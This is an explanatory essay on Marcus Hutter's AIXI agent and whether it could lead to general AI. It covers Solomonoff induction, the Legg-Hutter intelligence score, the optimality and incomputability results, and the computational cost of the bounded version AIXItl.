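# Is AIXI, or a logic-based agent like it, a plausible route to the first general AI?

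## What is AIXI, and what would it mean for it to be a route to general AI?

AIXI (pronounced "ike-see") is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in a world it knows nothing about beforehand. The German computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which combined an existing theory of prediction with an existing theory of decision. The agent considers every computable way the world might work, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly. Whether it could still lead to the first general AI, roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work a person can, depends on what "lead to" means.

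### The agent and its environment

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The environment is everything that receives the agent's actions, whether that is a chess opponent or a stock market. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can, and it can do so only through its actions.

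Hutter's doctoral student Shane Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, illustrates the loop with a game. On each turn someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will show before the coins settle. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the dollar or nothing is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess "one". If the coins are heavily biased, the best guess may be "none" or "two", and a player who does not know the bias has to learn it while playing. Legg points out that the same framework can describe landing an aeroplane or writing an award-winning novel.

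However, "as much reward as it can" doesn't specify over what period. Suppose one agent earns 0.5 on every turn from the start, while another earns 0.1 a turn for 90 turns, works out the best behaviour, and earns 1 a turn from then on. After 100 turns the first has 50 and the second has 19. After 1,000 turns they have 500 and 919. Which agent is better depends on how far ahead the designer wants it to look, so the agent's definition has to include a time horizon or a discount on later rewards.

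### Belief and evidence

An agent in an unknown environment must learn from what it sees, and AIXI learns by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior for each hypothesis, which is the hypothesis's probability before the evidence. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled values are the posteriors, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the evidence.

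Legg again uses the example of a coin, which may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed, each with a prior of 1/3. Four tosses all land heads. The probability of that result is 1 for a two-headed coin, 1/16 for a fair coin and 0 for a two-tailed coin, so the posteriors are 16/17, 1/17 and 0. A Bayesian predicts the fifth toss by averaging over the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors, rather than using only the most likely one. The probability of another head is therefore 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34. AIXI does the same on a much larger scale, averaging over every hypothesis that fits the history.

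The prior is hard to choose. Three kinds of coin can share the probability equally, but a real environment allows infinitely many hypotheses, some of them implausible. After 1, 3, 5, 7, almost everyone expects 9. The formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) fits those four numbers just as well but gives 33 as the fifth. Most people would call the odd numbers the better guess because they are simpler. This preference is known as Occam's razor, and a machine can apply it only if someone defines "simpler".

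### Simplicity as program length

AIXI measures complexity by the length of a computer program. A program is a finite list of instructions, such as a single line of C that prints the digit 1 forever. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. An ordinary laptop would be one if it had unlimited memory and never broke down. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer. An endless row of 1s has very low complexity. The digits of π seem to have no pattern, but their complexity is also fairly low, although Legg estimates that the C program for them would be at least ten times as long as the program for the 1s. A long record of coin tosses usually has a complexity about equal to its own length, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

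Complexity then gives the universal prior, which assigns a program of n bits a weight of 2 to the power of minus n. This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the chance, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Every program gets some weight, but short programs get far more than long ones.

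The choice of universal computer makes an object's Kolmogorov complexity somewhat arbitrary, but switching computers changes it by no more than a constant, because any universal computer can simulate any other using an interpreter program of fixed length. The size of that constant can matter a good deal when there is little data. The harder problem is that Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, because a very short program might run for so long before producing the object that nobody can tell whether it will ever finish.

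### From Solomonoff to DeepMind

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop usually considered the birth of AI, published the universal prior, which he used to predict sequences of bits. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed program length as a measure of information in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin developed closely related ideas from 1966 on. The forecasts of Solomonoff's predictor don't affect what happens next, just as an astronomer's predictions don't affect the movement of the planets.

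Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. Decision theory already described the best agent for a known environment, and he replaced the known environment with a Solomonoff-style mixture of all computable ones. He first called the result AIξ, after the Greek letter xi that stands for the universal prior. In his abstract, he calls the model's uncomputability its "major drawback". His 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the full theory, and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, is a more accessible textbook.

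The other landmark is Legg's 2008 thesis, which sets out the Legg-Hutter score, a measure of machine intelligence that he and Hutter had drawn from the theory. An agent's score is its expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. In his abstract, Legg asks whether artificial intelligence has then been solved and answers "Not quite", because the theory assumes infinite computing resources. He adds that mainstream researchers had adopted none of the attempts to scale it down. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014, and Hutter is now a senior researcher there.

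Despite these careers, DeepMind's own researchers do not claim that AIXI lies behind the company's systems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with both Hutter and Legg among its fourteen authors, write that modern AI developments "are not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". This is stronger evidence than the same remark from a critic, because it comes from the people with most reason to claim the credit. The tone has also changed since *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in which Hutter (2012) likened the theory to superstring theory in physics, as the most promising candidate for unifying its field, and thought that the first working approximations had silenced the complaint that it was only a theory.

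### What counts as general AI

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "general AI" has that meaning from here on. The system need not match experts, but it must be broad, so a program that beats every human at Go does not qualify. The first such system would probably be far better than people at many things, because existing models already are and fall short of this definition for lack of generality.

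The Legg-Hutter score measures intelligence on a continuum, and the authors see no need to fix the exact point at which general AI begins. They also concede that a standard based on human performance changes over time, since people can do more with better tools and schooling. They settle on what individuals can do today as the standard.

Others have long defined the target differently. Hutter asks for systems able to solve "a wide range of problems generally regarded to require human-level intelligence", and he complains in the same article that the field has no general agreement on what intelligence is. Legg defines intelligence without mentioning humans, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The choice of definition affects AIXI's prospects, because building a good AIXI-like agent may be quite a different goal from building a good office worker. No agent beats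 AIXI on average over all computable environments, but most of those environments are of no interest to anybody, and a system could reach the human median on the tasks people care about while scoring poorly on the rest.

### Three meanings of "route"

The most literal way to take this route would be to build a bounded version of AIXI. The exact agent cannot be computed, but Hutter's 2000 paper already contains a computable version, AIXItl. Its premise is that some program of limited length, running for a limited time on each turn, behaves intelligently enough for our purposes. If so, a machine could run every program up to that length for that long and follow the best of them. Hutter compares the idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. The difficult part is identifying the best program.

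In a looser sense, the route is to scale up approximations of AIXI. The designer keeps AIXI's outline, a learned mixture of models plus planning, but reduces the computation by using a small family of models instead of all programs and sampling possible futures instead of searching them exhaustively. The best-known example is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It learned noughts and crosses, a version of Pac-Man and simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. This route leads to general AI only if such agents keep improving as they get more computing power and better parts.

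In the third and weakest sense, the theory guides people who build something else. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which does not translate directly into a recipe for a modern combustion engine. Legg's thesis contains a modest example, which is useful but very far from general AI. A common method in reinforcement learning revises its estimate of future reward after every step, and someone normally has to tune the size of each revision by hand. Hutter had derived a formula for that size in unpublished notes, in work that grew out of attempts to scale AIXI down. Legg checked the proofs in the notes, picked this formula as the most promising candidate, and turned it into working algorithms. In a small simulated grid with a wind blowing across it, these did better than two standard algorithms, though only slightly better than one of them.

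An objection to AIXI as a route in one of these senses may be much weaker against another. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that brute-force algorithms that approach AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for only linear gains in intelligence. This nearly rules out building a bounded AIXI. It is a much weaker objection to an approximation with a narrow family of models, because the family is narrowed to avoid needing so much computing power. And even if every approximation so far stalled at simple games, the theory could still help explain why some quite different learning method works, just as thermodynamics is useful to engineers who never build an ideal engine.

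Objections to AIXI as an ideal apply more widely. AIXI considers only computable environments, and since AIXI is not computable, no environment it considers can contain it. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world. A computable approximation that keeps the same strict separation between agent and environment may well inherit this fault, but a design that borrows only AIXI's account of prediction need not.

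If engineers reach general AI by trial and error and a theorist then shows that their system resembles AIXI, the theory will have explained the achievement but not led to it. To count as a route, even in the guiding sense, the theory has to change what somebody builds. Because the question is about the *first* general AI, it has to do so before other methods produce one.

### Why AIXI is not a logic-based agent

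People often mention AIXI in the same breath as logic-based agents, which store their knowledge as logical sentences and act on what they can prove from them. The grouping is understandable, because in both cases somebody specifies the whole agent mathematically before building any of it. "Formal agent design" is a fair name for the pair. The reasoning inside is of a different sort, however. Logical reasoning "plays no direct role" in the theory, Hutter writes, and in his view AI's real mistake was its early focus on deduction, at the expense of the probabilistic approach that Solomonoff and a few others favoured. (He admits that this is a caricature of the history.)

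A reasoner confined to deduction can prove that the coin that landed heads four times is not two-tailed, but it can't prove whether the coin is fair, since a fair coin may also land heads four times running. The Bayesian puts the odds at 16 to 1 against a fair coin and can act on them. AIXI also acts on probabilities, and it would use logic only if it learned that doing so increased its reward. Only AIXItl has proof built in. Its implementation would include first-order logic and a theory of proofs, so that it could establish which of its candidate programs to trust.

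## How does AIXI choose an action, and what has been proved about it?

AIXI's decision rule fits on one line but is dense, so it is easier to start with an agent that already knows how its environment works. AIXI plans the same way and differs only in where its probabilities come from.

### Planning in a known environment

On step $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The interaction ends after step $m$. The true environment, $\mu$ (mu), determines the probability of every percept after any history of actions and percepts.

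The agent finds its best action by working backwards. On the last step it averages the reward of each action over the possible percepts and takes the best. On the step before that, each action can again lead to several percepts, but the agent now knows what the best final move is worth after each of them. The value $V$ of a history $h$ is therefore

$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{o,r} \mu(o,r \mid h,a)\,\big[\,r + V(h,a,o,r)\,\big]$$

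with a value of zero once step $m$ is over. For each action $a$, the sum averages the reward now plus the value of carrying on, and "max" takes the action with the highest average. Computer scientists call this method expectimax. A chess program searches in much the same way, except that it assumes the opponent will pick the worst reply for it, where expectimax takes an average. The maximising and averaging have to alternate because the agent chooses each later action after seeing the earlier percepts.

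*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses chess to show why the agent must add up all its future rewards. If an agent is rewarded only for winning a game and maximizes only its next reward, it has no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Rewarding it for the pieces on the board wouldn't help much, because an agent that looks only one move ahead would still play very badly.

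The value also depends on the complete history. Most reinforcement learning methods need situations to recur so that the agent can learn what usually follows them. Hutter considers an agent with a video camera that lives for about 4 billion steps and has 2^65,536 possible combinations of input and output, so it practically never sees the same thing twice.

### From one environment to all of them

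AIXI does not know $\mu$, so it uses a mixture of all the programs that could be its environment. Let $U$ be a universal computer. Given a program $q$ and a list of actions, $U$ produces a list of percepts. The program's weight under the universal prior is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The probability of a whole sequence of percepts is then the total weight of the programs that produce it:

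$$\xi(o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m \mid a_1 \ldots a_m) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbol $\xi$ is the letter xi in AIXI's name, and the colon under the sum means "such that". These programs are deterministic, but the sum also covers random environments, because a random environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. If the environment includes dice rolls, for example, the mixture has one deterministic environment for each way the dice could fall.

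Learning consists of applying Bayes' rule to these weights. In general, an environment $\nu$ (nu) that starts with weight $w_\nu$ has, after history $h$, the weight

$$w_\nu(h) = w_\nu \cdot \frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

where $\nu(h)$ and $\xi(h)$ are the probabilities that $\nu$ and the mixture gave to the percepts in $h$. Environments that predicted the history better than the mixture did gain weight, and the others lose it. With deterministic programs this is very simple. A program either reproduces the history exactly or it doesn't, so AIXI discards every program that has made a single mistake and leaves the rest in their original proportions.

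Putting $\xi$ in the place of $\mu$ and writing out every step gives AIXI's action on step $k$, in the form Hutter used in 2012:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\,r_k + \ldots + r_m\,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is best read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that fit the past and would also produce one particular future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future, from the present step to the end of the agent's life. To the left of them, each sum averages over the percepts of one step and each "max" picks the best action for that step. The dots stand for the steps in between. "Arg max" returns the best action itself instead of its value. The formula leaves out the rescaling in Bayes' rule, because dividing every weight by the same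 number does not change which action is best. No program can compute this expression exactly, but it is a complete definition once somebody has chosen $U$, $m$ and the sets of possible actions and percepts.

### A worked example

Suppose that only two programs could be the environment, and the agent can take action A or B. The programs are 2 and 3 bits long, so their prior weights are 1/4 and 1/8, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3.

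| | Weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 (2 bits) | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Environment 2 (3 bits) | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 |

With one step left, A earns 0.5 for certain. B earns 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 on average, so the agent takes A.

With three steps left, the agent can use what it learns. If it tries B and gets nothing, it is in environment 1 and takes A twice, for a total of 1. If it gets 1, it is in environment 2 and takes B twice more, for a total of 3. Trying B first therefore yields an average total of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3, or about 1.67, which beats the 1.5 from taking A every time. The agent tries B first, even though B is the worse action for that step.

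| Plan for three steps | Total in environment 1 | Total in environment 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B first, then the better action | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| B every time | 0 | 3 | 1 |

AIXI explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward later, whereas many reinforcement learning systems explore because their designers added random actions or a bonus for novelty. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI also stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

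How readily the agent explores depends on the prior. In this example, trying B is worthwhile when the number of steps left is greater than the odds against environment 2. Those odds are 2 to 1, so the agent is indifferent with two steps left and explores with three. If the program for environment 2 were 10 bits long, the odds would be 256 to 1, and the agent would try B only with more than 256 steps left. Each extra bit in the program doubles this threshold.

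### How far ahead to look

The result therefore depends heavily on the horizon, and the theory does not settle what that should be. One option is to give the agent an endless life but multiply each reward by a constant factor below 1 for every step of delay. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a factor of 0.95 as an example. A reward of 0.7 that is 100 steps away is then worth just over 0.004 now, and the agent effectively plans about 20 steps ahead. In the 10-bit version of environment 2, this agent would never try B.

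Any fixed horizon has this problem, because some task always needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter find it more promising to divide the reward on step $i$ by $i^2$, which makes the agent's horizon grow roughly in proportion to its age. They note that people seem to do something similar, since someone aged $k$ rarely plans more than $k$ years ahead. For their own measure of intelligence, they use a simpler method and allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

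### What the theorems show about prediction

The strongest results concern AIXI's predictions. Suppose that a program generates an endless sequence of bits, and that Solomonoff's predictor, which uses the universal prior, gives a probability for each bit before seeing it. Let $p_t$ be the probability that it gave to the bit that actually came on step $t$. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-p_t)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K$$

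where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm and $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. The left side is the predictor's total squared error over all time, and it is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

The proof is short. For any probability $p$, the squared error $(1-p)^2$ is at most $-\frac{1}{2}\ln p$. Adding these logarithms over all the steps gives the logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the whole sequence. That probability is at least $2^{-K}$, because the shortest program for the sequence alone contributes that much.

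If the shortest program has 100 bits, the total error is at most about 35. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability below one half, the total error grows by more than a quarter, so this can happen at most 138 times in an endless sequence. The predictor needs no information about the program except that it exists.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar bound for random sequences whose probabilities some program can compute. For these sequences, the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones. Hutter later extended the result from errors to any bounded loss, and showed that the predictor's average loss approaches that of a predictor which knows the true probabilities. The gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of predictions. He concludes that, computation aside, sequence prediction is a solved problem, which seems fair if the sequence comes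 from a computable source.

### What the theorems show about action

AIXI inherits this accuracy, but only for the actions it takes, so its good predictions are not enough to guarantee good decisions. In the example, an agent that always took A would correctly predict a reward of 0.5 every time, but it would never find out what reward B gives.

Hutter gives another example of how much harder acting is than predicting. Suppose that one output earns a reward of 1 and every other output earns 0, as with a password. If the password is a random string of 20 bits, any agent may need about a million attempts, because a wrong guess rules out only itself. A predictor watching a sequence from a 20-bit program assigns the correct bit a probability below one half at most 27 times. The number of mistakes grows in line with the complexity of the environment in prediction, but can grow exponentially in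 action. Hutter argues that this is not a flaw in AIXI, since no agent without inside knowledge could do better. That is a good defence of AIXI in comparison with other agents, but it also means that no theorem can guarantee fast learning in every simple environment.

AIXI's most basic optimality result follows from its definition. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as the best policy in the mixture environment. AIXI is therefore Bayes-optimal, which means no policy has a higher expected reward under the same prior.

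AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proves this in a few lines in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, because every environment has a positive weight. But AIXI has the highest weighted average, so no such policy exists.

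In the example, taking B every time is not Pareto optimal, because trying B first and then adapting earns more in environment 1 and the same in environment 2. Taking A every time is Pareto optimal, though, because no other plan earns 1.5 in environment 1. Pareto optimality rules out clearly wasteful plans but allows many others. Hutter calls it a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

He also proves a stronger version, called balanced Pareto optimality. If another policy beats AIXI in some environments, that policy's weighted losses in other environments must be at least as large as its weighted gains. Taking A every time gains half a point in environment 1 and loses one and a half in environment 2, which after weighting is a gain of 1/3 against a loss of 1/2. Because environments with longer programs get less weight, a rival that gives up a thousandth of a point in one environment could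 gain about a full point in another whose program is 10 bits longer. The theorem therefore guarantees little about AIXI's performance in complicated environments.

A stronger requirement is that the agent eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start. Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per step approaches the best possible as its lifespan grows. He shows with an example that no policy can do this for all computable environments. In one environment, the first action decides between "heaven", with a reward of 1 on every step, and "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In another, the same actions have the opposite effects. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before it acts, and it cannot undo its first action, so whichever action it chooses leads to hell in one of them.

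Hutter's theorem therefore applies only to classes of environments for which some policy is self-optimising. For any such class, the Bayesian agent that uses a mixture over the class is self-optimising too, and its designer doesn't need to know the successful policy or build it in. AIXI's own class contains heaven and hell, so the theorem covers only variants of AIXI with a narrower class.

Ergodic Markov decision processes are one class that meets the condition. In these, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and some policy visits every state again and again, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter's proof uses a very crude policy. Over a lifetime of $m$ steps, it acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best plan for that estimate. The average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$, multiplied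 by a constant that depends on the environment. For a million steps, the random phase would last about 10,000 steps, and $m^{-1/3}$ is a hundredth.

This result doesn't show that the Bayesian agent catches up quickly. If some policy comes within a given distance of the best possible total reward in every environment of the class, the Bayesian agent is guaranteed only to come within that distance divided by the prior weight of the true environment. For an environment with a weight of one in a million, the bound on its shortfall is a million times larger. The agent may do better than this, but a result about the very long run is not much help to somebody who wants a machine to learn within a human lifetime.

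Kim and Lee use a different standard of long-run optimality, called strong asymptotic optimality. It requires an agent's prospects to eventually be as good as any agent's could be from the position it has reached, so past mistakes don't count against it. Even an agent stuck in hell meets the standard, because nothing better is available from there. Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that every agent that never acts at random, including AIXI, fails even a slightly relaxed version of this standard. Kim and Lee's agent occasionally acts at random. Under certain assumptions, it comes as close to the standard as its designer likes, but it is not necessarily self-optimising in Hutter's sense.

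### The Legg-Hutter score

Written as a formula, the Legg-Hutter score of a policy $\pi$ (pi) is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the policy can expect there. The symbol $\Upsilon$ is the Greek letter upsilon. The weights add up to no more than 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

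The last column of the table of plans is the same kind of calculation, with two environments instead of infinitely many. AIXI is the policy that maximizes this weighted average, so with the same weights and the same rule for rewards it has the highest score by definition. Its top score is therefore not evidence that it is intelligent without a separate argument that the score is a good measure of intelligence.

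Legg and Hutter argue that most informal definitions of intelligence share the idea of an ability to do well in a wide range of environments. They give simpler environments more weight, partly because an infinite set cannot have equal weights and partly because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. They point out that intelligence tests reward people for continuing a number series in the simplest way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decision-making across many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because what test designers count as a clever answer doesn't show that the world an agent has to act in is likely to be simple. Someone who rejects the weights can accept every theorem about AIXI and still doubt that the agent with the highest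 score is the most intelligent.

An environment with a low weight can still be easy. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the score is computable only in the limit, so turning it into a usable test takes further work.

### What "optimal" means

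AIXI is optimal on average under its prior, but it can do worse than other agents in a particular environment. In environment 1 of the example, the agent that tries B first gets 1, while an agent that sticks to A gets 1.5.

Legg and Hutter make the same point with a story. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and a player who answers "No" loses it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player has settled on "Yes". But the questioner intends to shoot anyone who gives that answer in round 13, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by answering "No". Legg and Hutter still regard "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

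In 2003 Hutter defined an agent as universally optimal if it can learn any learnable task and no program needs significantly fewer steps. He expected AIXI to meet this standard, but labelled the statement a claim, not a theorem. In 2012 he still described AIXI only as "likely" to be optimal in stronger senses than those he had proved.

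## Can AIXI be computed, even roughly?

The theorems about AIXI do not account for how long its calculations take. Critics therefore call the agent intractable, a complaint that combines three different problems. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, the bounded versions that a computer could run are far too slow, and planning takes a lot of computation even for an agent that already has a perfect model of its world.

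### Why no program can compute AIXI

To find the probability of a history, AIXI adds up the weights of all the programs that reproduce it. The obvious way to find those programs is to run each one and compare its output with the history. But some programs print the first few percepts correctly and then keep running without printing anything. They may print the next percept after another billion steps, or never.

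The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself finish, and then does the opposite. It would run forever if the first program predicted that it would stop, and stop if the first predicted that it would run forever, so either prediction would be wrong.

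A computer can still approximate AIXI's sum from below. It runs all programs in parallel, starting new ones as it goes, and adds each program's weight to the total once that program has printed the history. The total never falls, and it eventually gets as close to the true value as anyone likes. Suppose the total is 0.30 after a day and a 5-bit program is still running. If that program eventually prints the history, the total will rise by 1/32, or about 0.03, but there may be no way to find out whether the program will do so. Predictions are even harder to approximate, because the probability of the next percept is the ratio of two such totals, which can rise or fall even though neither total ever falls.

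A cleverer method that avoids running the programs wouldn't help either, because no program can compute Solomonoff's predictor. If one could, a second program could use it to find the probability that the next bit is 1, then print 0 if that probability is more than one half and 1 otherwise. The predictor would never give the correct bit a probability above one half, so its total squared error would grow by at least a quarter on every step. But the limit on the predictor's errors makes that total finite for any sequence that a program generates, so the first program can't exist.

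*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies a similar trick to the whole agent. If AIXI were computable, someone could write an environment that contains a copy of it. This environment gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 on every step after the agent does anything else. Because the environment is a program, it has a positive weight in AIXI's mixture. As AIXI kept receiving no reward, the reward it expected from carrying on would shrink towards zero, while the reward it expected from doing something else would stay above a fixed positive amount. AIXI would eventually have to depart from its own behaviour, which is impossible, so AIXI is not computable.

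The same construction works against any program that chooses actions by a fixed rule. For every such agent, there is a computable environment in which it earns no reward while almost any other behaviour earns the maximum, so no program can do well in every computable environment. But such an environment has to contain a copy of the agent, so the result is a poor reason to doubt that a program could do well in ordinary environments.

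### Approaching the answer in the limit

Some incomputable quantities are limit-computable, which means a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one or get ever closer to it. Anyone can stop the program at any time and use its current answer. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer cannot approach it and it is useless as a guide to practical research. Hutter wrote in 2003 that a program could approach AIXI's actions this way, but his 2015 paper with Leike identifies two obstacles.

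One difficulty is ties. Suppose actions A and B are both worth exactly 0.5, and a program's estimates of their values take turns rising towards 0.5. The estimate for A reaches 0.49, then B's reaches 0.495, then A's reaches 0.499, then B's reaches 0.4995, and so on. Both estimates converge, but the leading action never stops changing, so the program never settles on one, though either would be fine. It can avoid this by switching only when another action leads by more than a fixed margin, but it will then sometimes choose an action very slightly worse than the best.

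The other obstacle is that some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, which amounts to the end of the agent's life. For an agent with an endless horizon, Hutter's 2005 definition counted only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter show that this can lead the agent to choose the smaller reward. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives almost no reward and lets the world continue without any further reward. The agent takes the second action. The definition also makes the calculation harder, because no finite amount of running time can confirm that a program will go on forever. Leike and Hutter replace it with a definition that counts each reward as it arrives, whether or not the world continues.

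With this change, AIXI has a limit-computable version that comes within any chosen error of the best expected reward. The error can shrink towards zero as the agent ages, so Leike and Hutter consider the restriction mild.

They state without qualification in their abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable, but they prove this only for the older definition with an endless horizon, using a specially constructed universal computer. For the newer definition, the longer version of the paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), proves only that the exact agent is incomputable. It also describes a limit-computable agent that adds periods of pure exploration to AIXI. If this agent's horizon grows slowly enough, the average gap between its performance and the best possible from the situation it has reached shrinks to zero in every computable environment.

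Limit-computability is still far from a working program. Nobody can tell when the current answer is good enough to act on, and Hutter calls the convergence "extremely slow" and of no direct practical use.

AIXI's incomputability comes from learning, not planning. If the agent knows the environment's probabilities, and the environment never ends, an ordinary program can find a near-optimal action in finite time. The same is true if the agent considers only a limited family of models that all finish their calculations. The halting problem therefore prevents a program from using AIXI's complete list of hypotheses, but not from weighing hypotheses and planning with them as AIXI does.

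### AIXItl, step by step

Ideally, a computable version of AIXI that uses $t$ computing steps per turn would be at least as intelligent as every program with the same limit. Hutter suspected that no such agent exists and settled for AIXItl, which takes $2^l$ times as long, where $l$ is the maximum length in bits of the programs it is compared with.

AIXItl searches through programs that choose actions, and leaves the learning and planning to them. On every turn, each program must give an action and a rating, which is its estimate of the reward it will collect. A more obvious approach would be to keep AIXI's sum over environments and give each environment program a time limit, but Hutter considered this approximation too crude.

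1. Before its first turn, it goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length. It looks for proofs that a particular program never overestimates itself, meaning that its rating never exceeds the reward that AIXI's mixture would expect from following it.
2. It keeps the programs for which it has found a proof and discards any that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. On every turn, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far and stops each one after $t$ computing steps. A program that has not answered by then gets a rating of zero.
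4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest rating, and may follow a different program on the next turn.

Without the proofs, a useless program could be chosen every time by giving an enormous estimate of its own reward. Underestimates are allowed because they only make a program less likely to be chosen. Allowing them also makes sense because a computer can approximate the probabilities in AIXI's mixture only from below.

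AIXItl follows only programs with a short enough proof that they never overestimate their expected reward under AIXI's mixture. Its own estimate is therefore never too high, and is at least as high as that of any such program within its limits. But the proof requirement is severe, because a program may play superb chess and still have no short proof of this kind. AIXItl would ignore it and might follow a much worse program that has one.

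*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, another of Hutter's papers from 2000, gives the computation times. The search for proofs takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, where $l_P$ is the maximum length of a proof in bits. After that, each turn takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$. The table shows the resulting times for a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, if each program gets only 1,000 steps.

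| Maximum program length | Number of programs, about | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | $10^{15}$ | 1 second |
| 75 bits | $4 \times 10^{22}$ | 1.2 years |
| 100 bits | $10^{30}$ | 40 million years |
| 400 bits | $10^{120}$ | $10^{98}$ years |

Four hundred bits is about 50 characters of text. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the whole observable universe could have performed about $10^{120}$ operations since the Big Bang. AIXItl would need more than that for a single action. This excludes the search for proofs, which would probably take more computation, since a proof about a program is usually longer than the program itself.

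A program for general AI would almost certainly need more than 400 bits. The human genome, a very rough comparison, has about 6 billion bits. Even if only one in 10,000 of them mattered for the brain's ability to learn, that would leave 600,000 bits, and $2^{600{,}000}$ has about 180,000 digits.

The designer could shorten the required program by choosing a universal computer with useful routines built in. A 50-byte program can do a great deal if one of its instructions means "recognise the objects in this picture". But somebody would have to write those routines, and the enumeration would contribute very little to the result.

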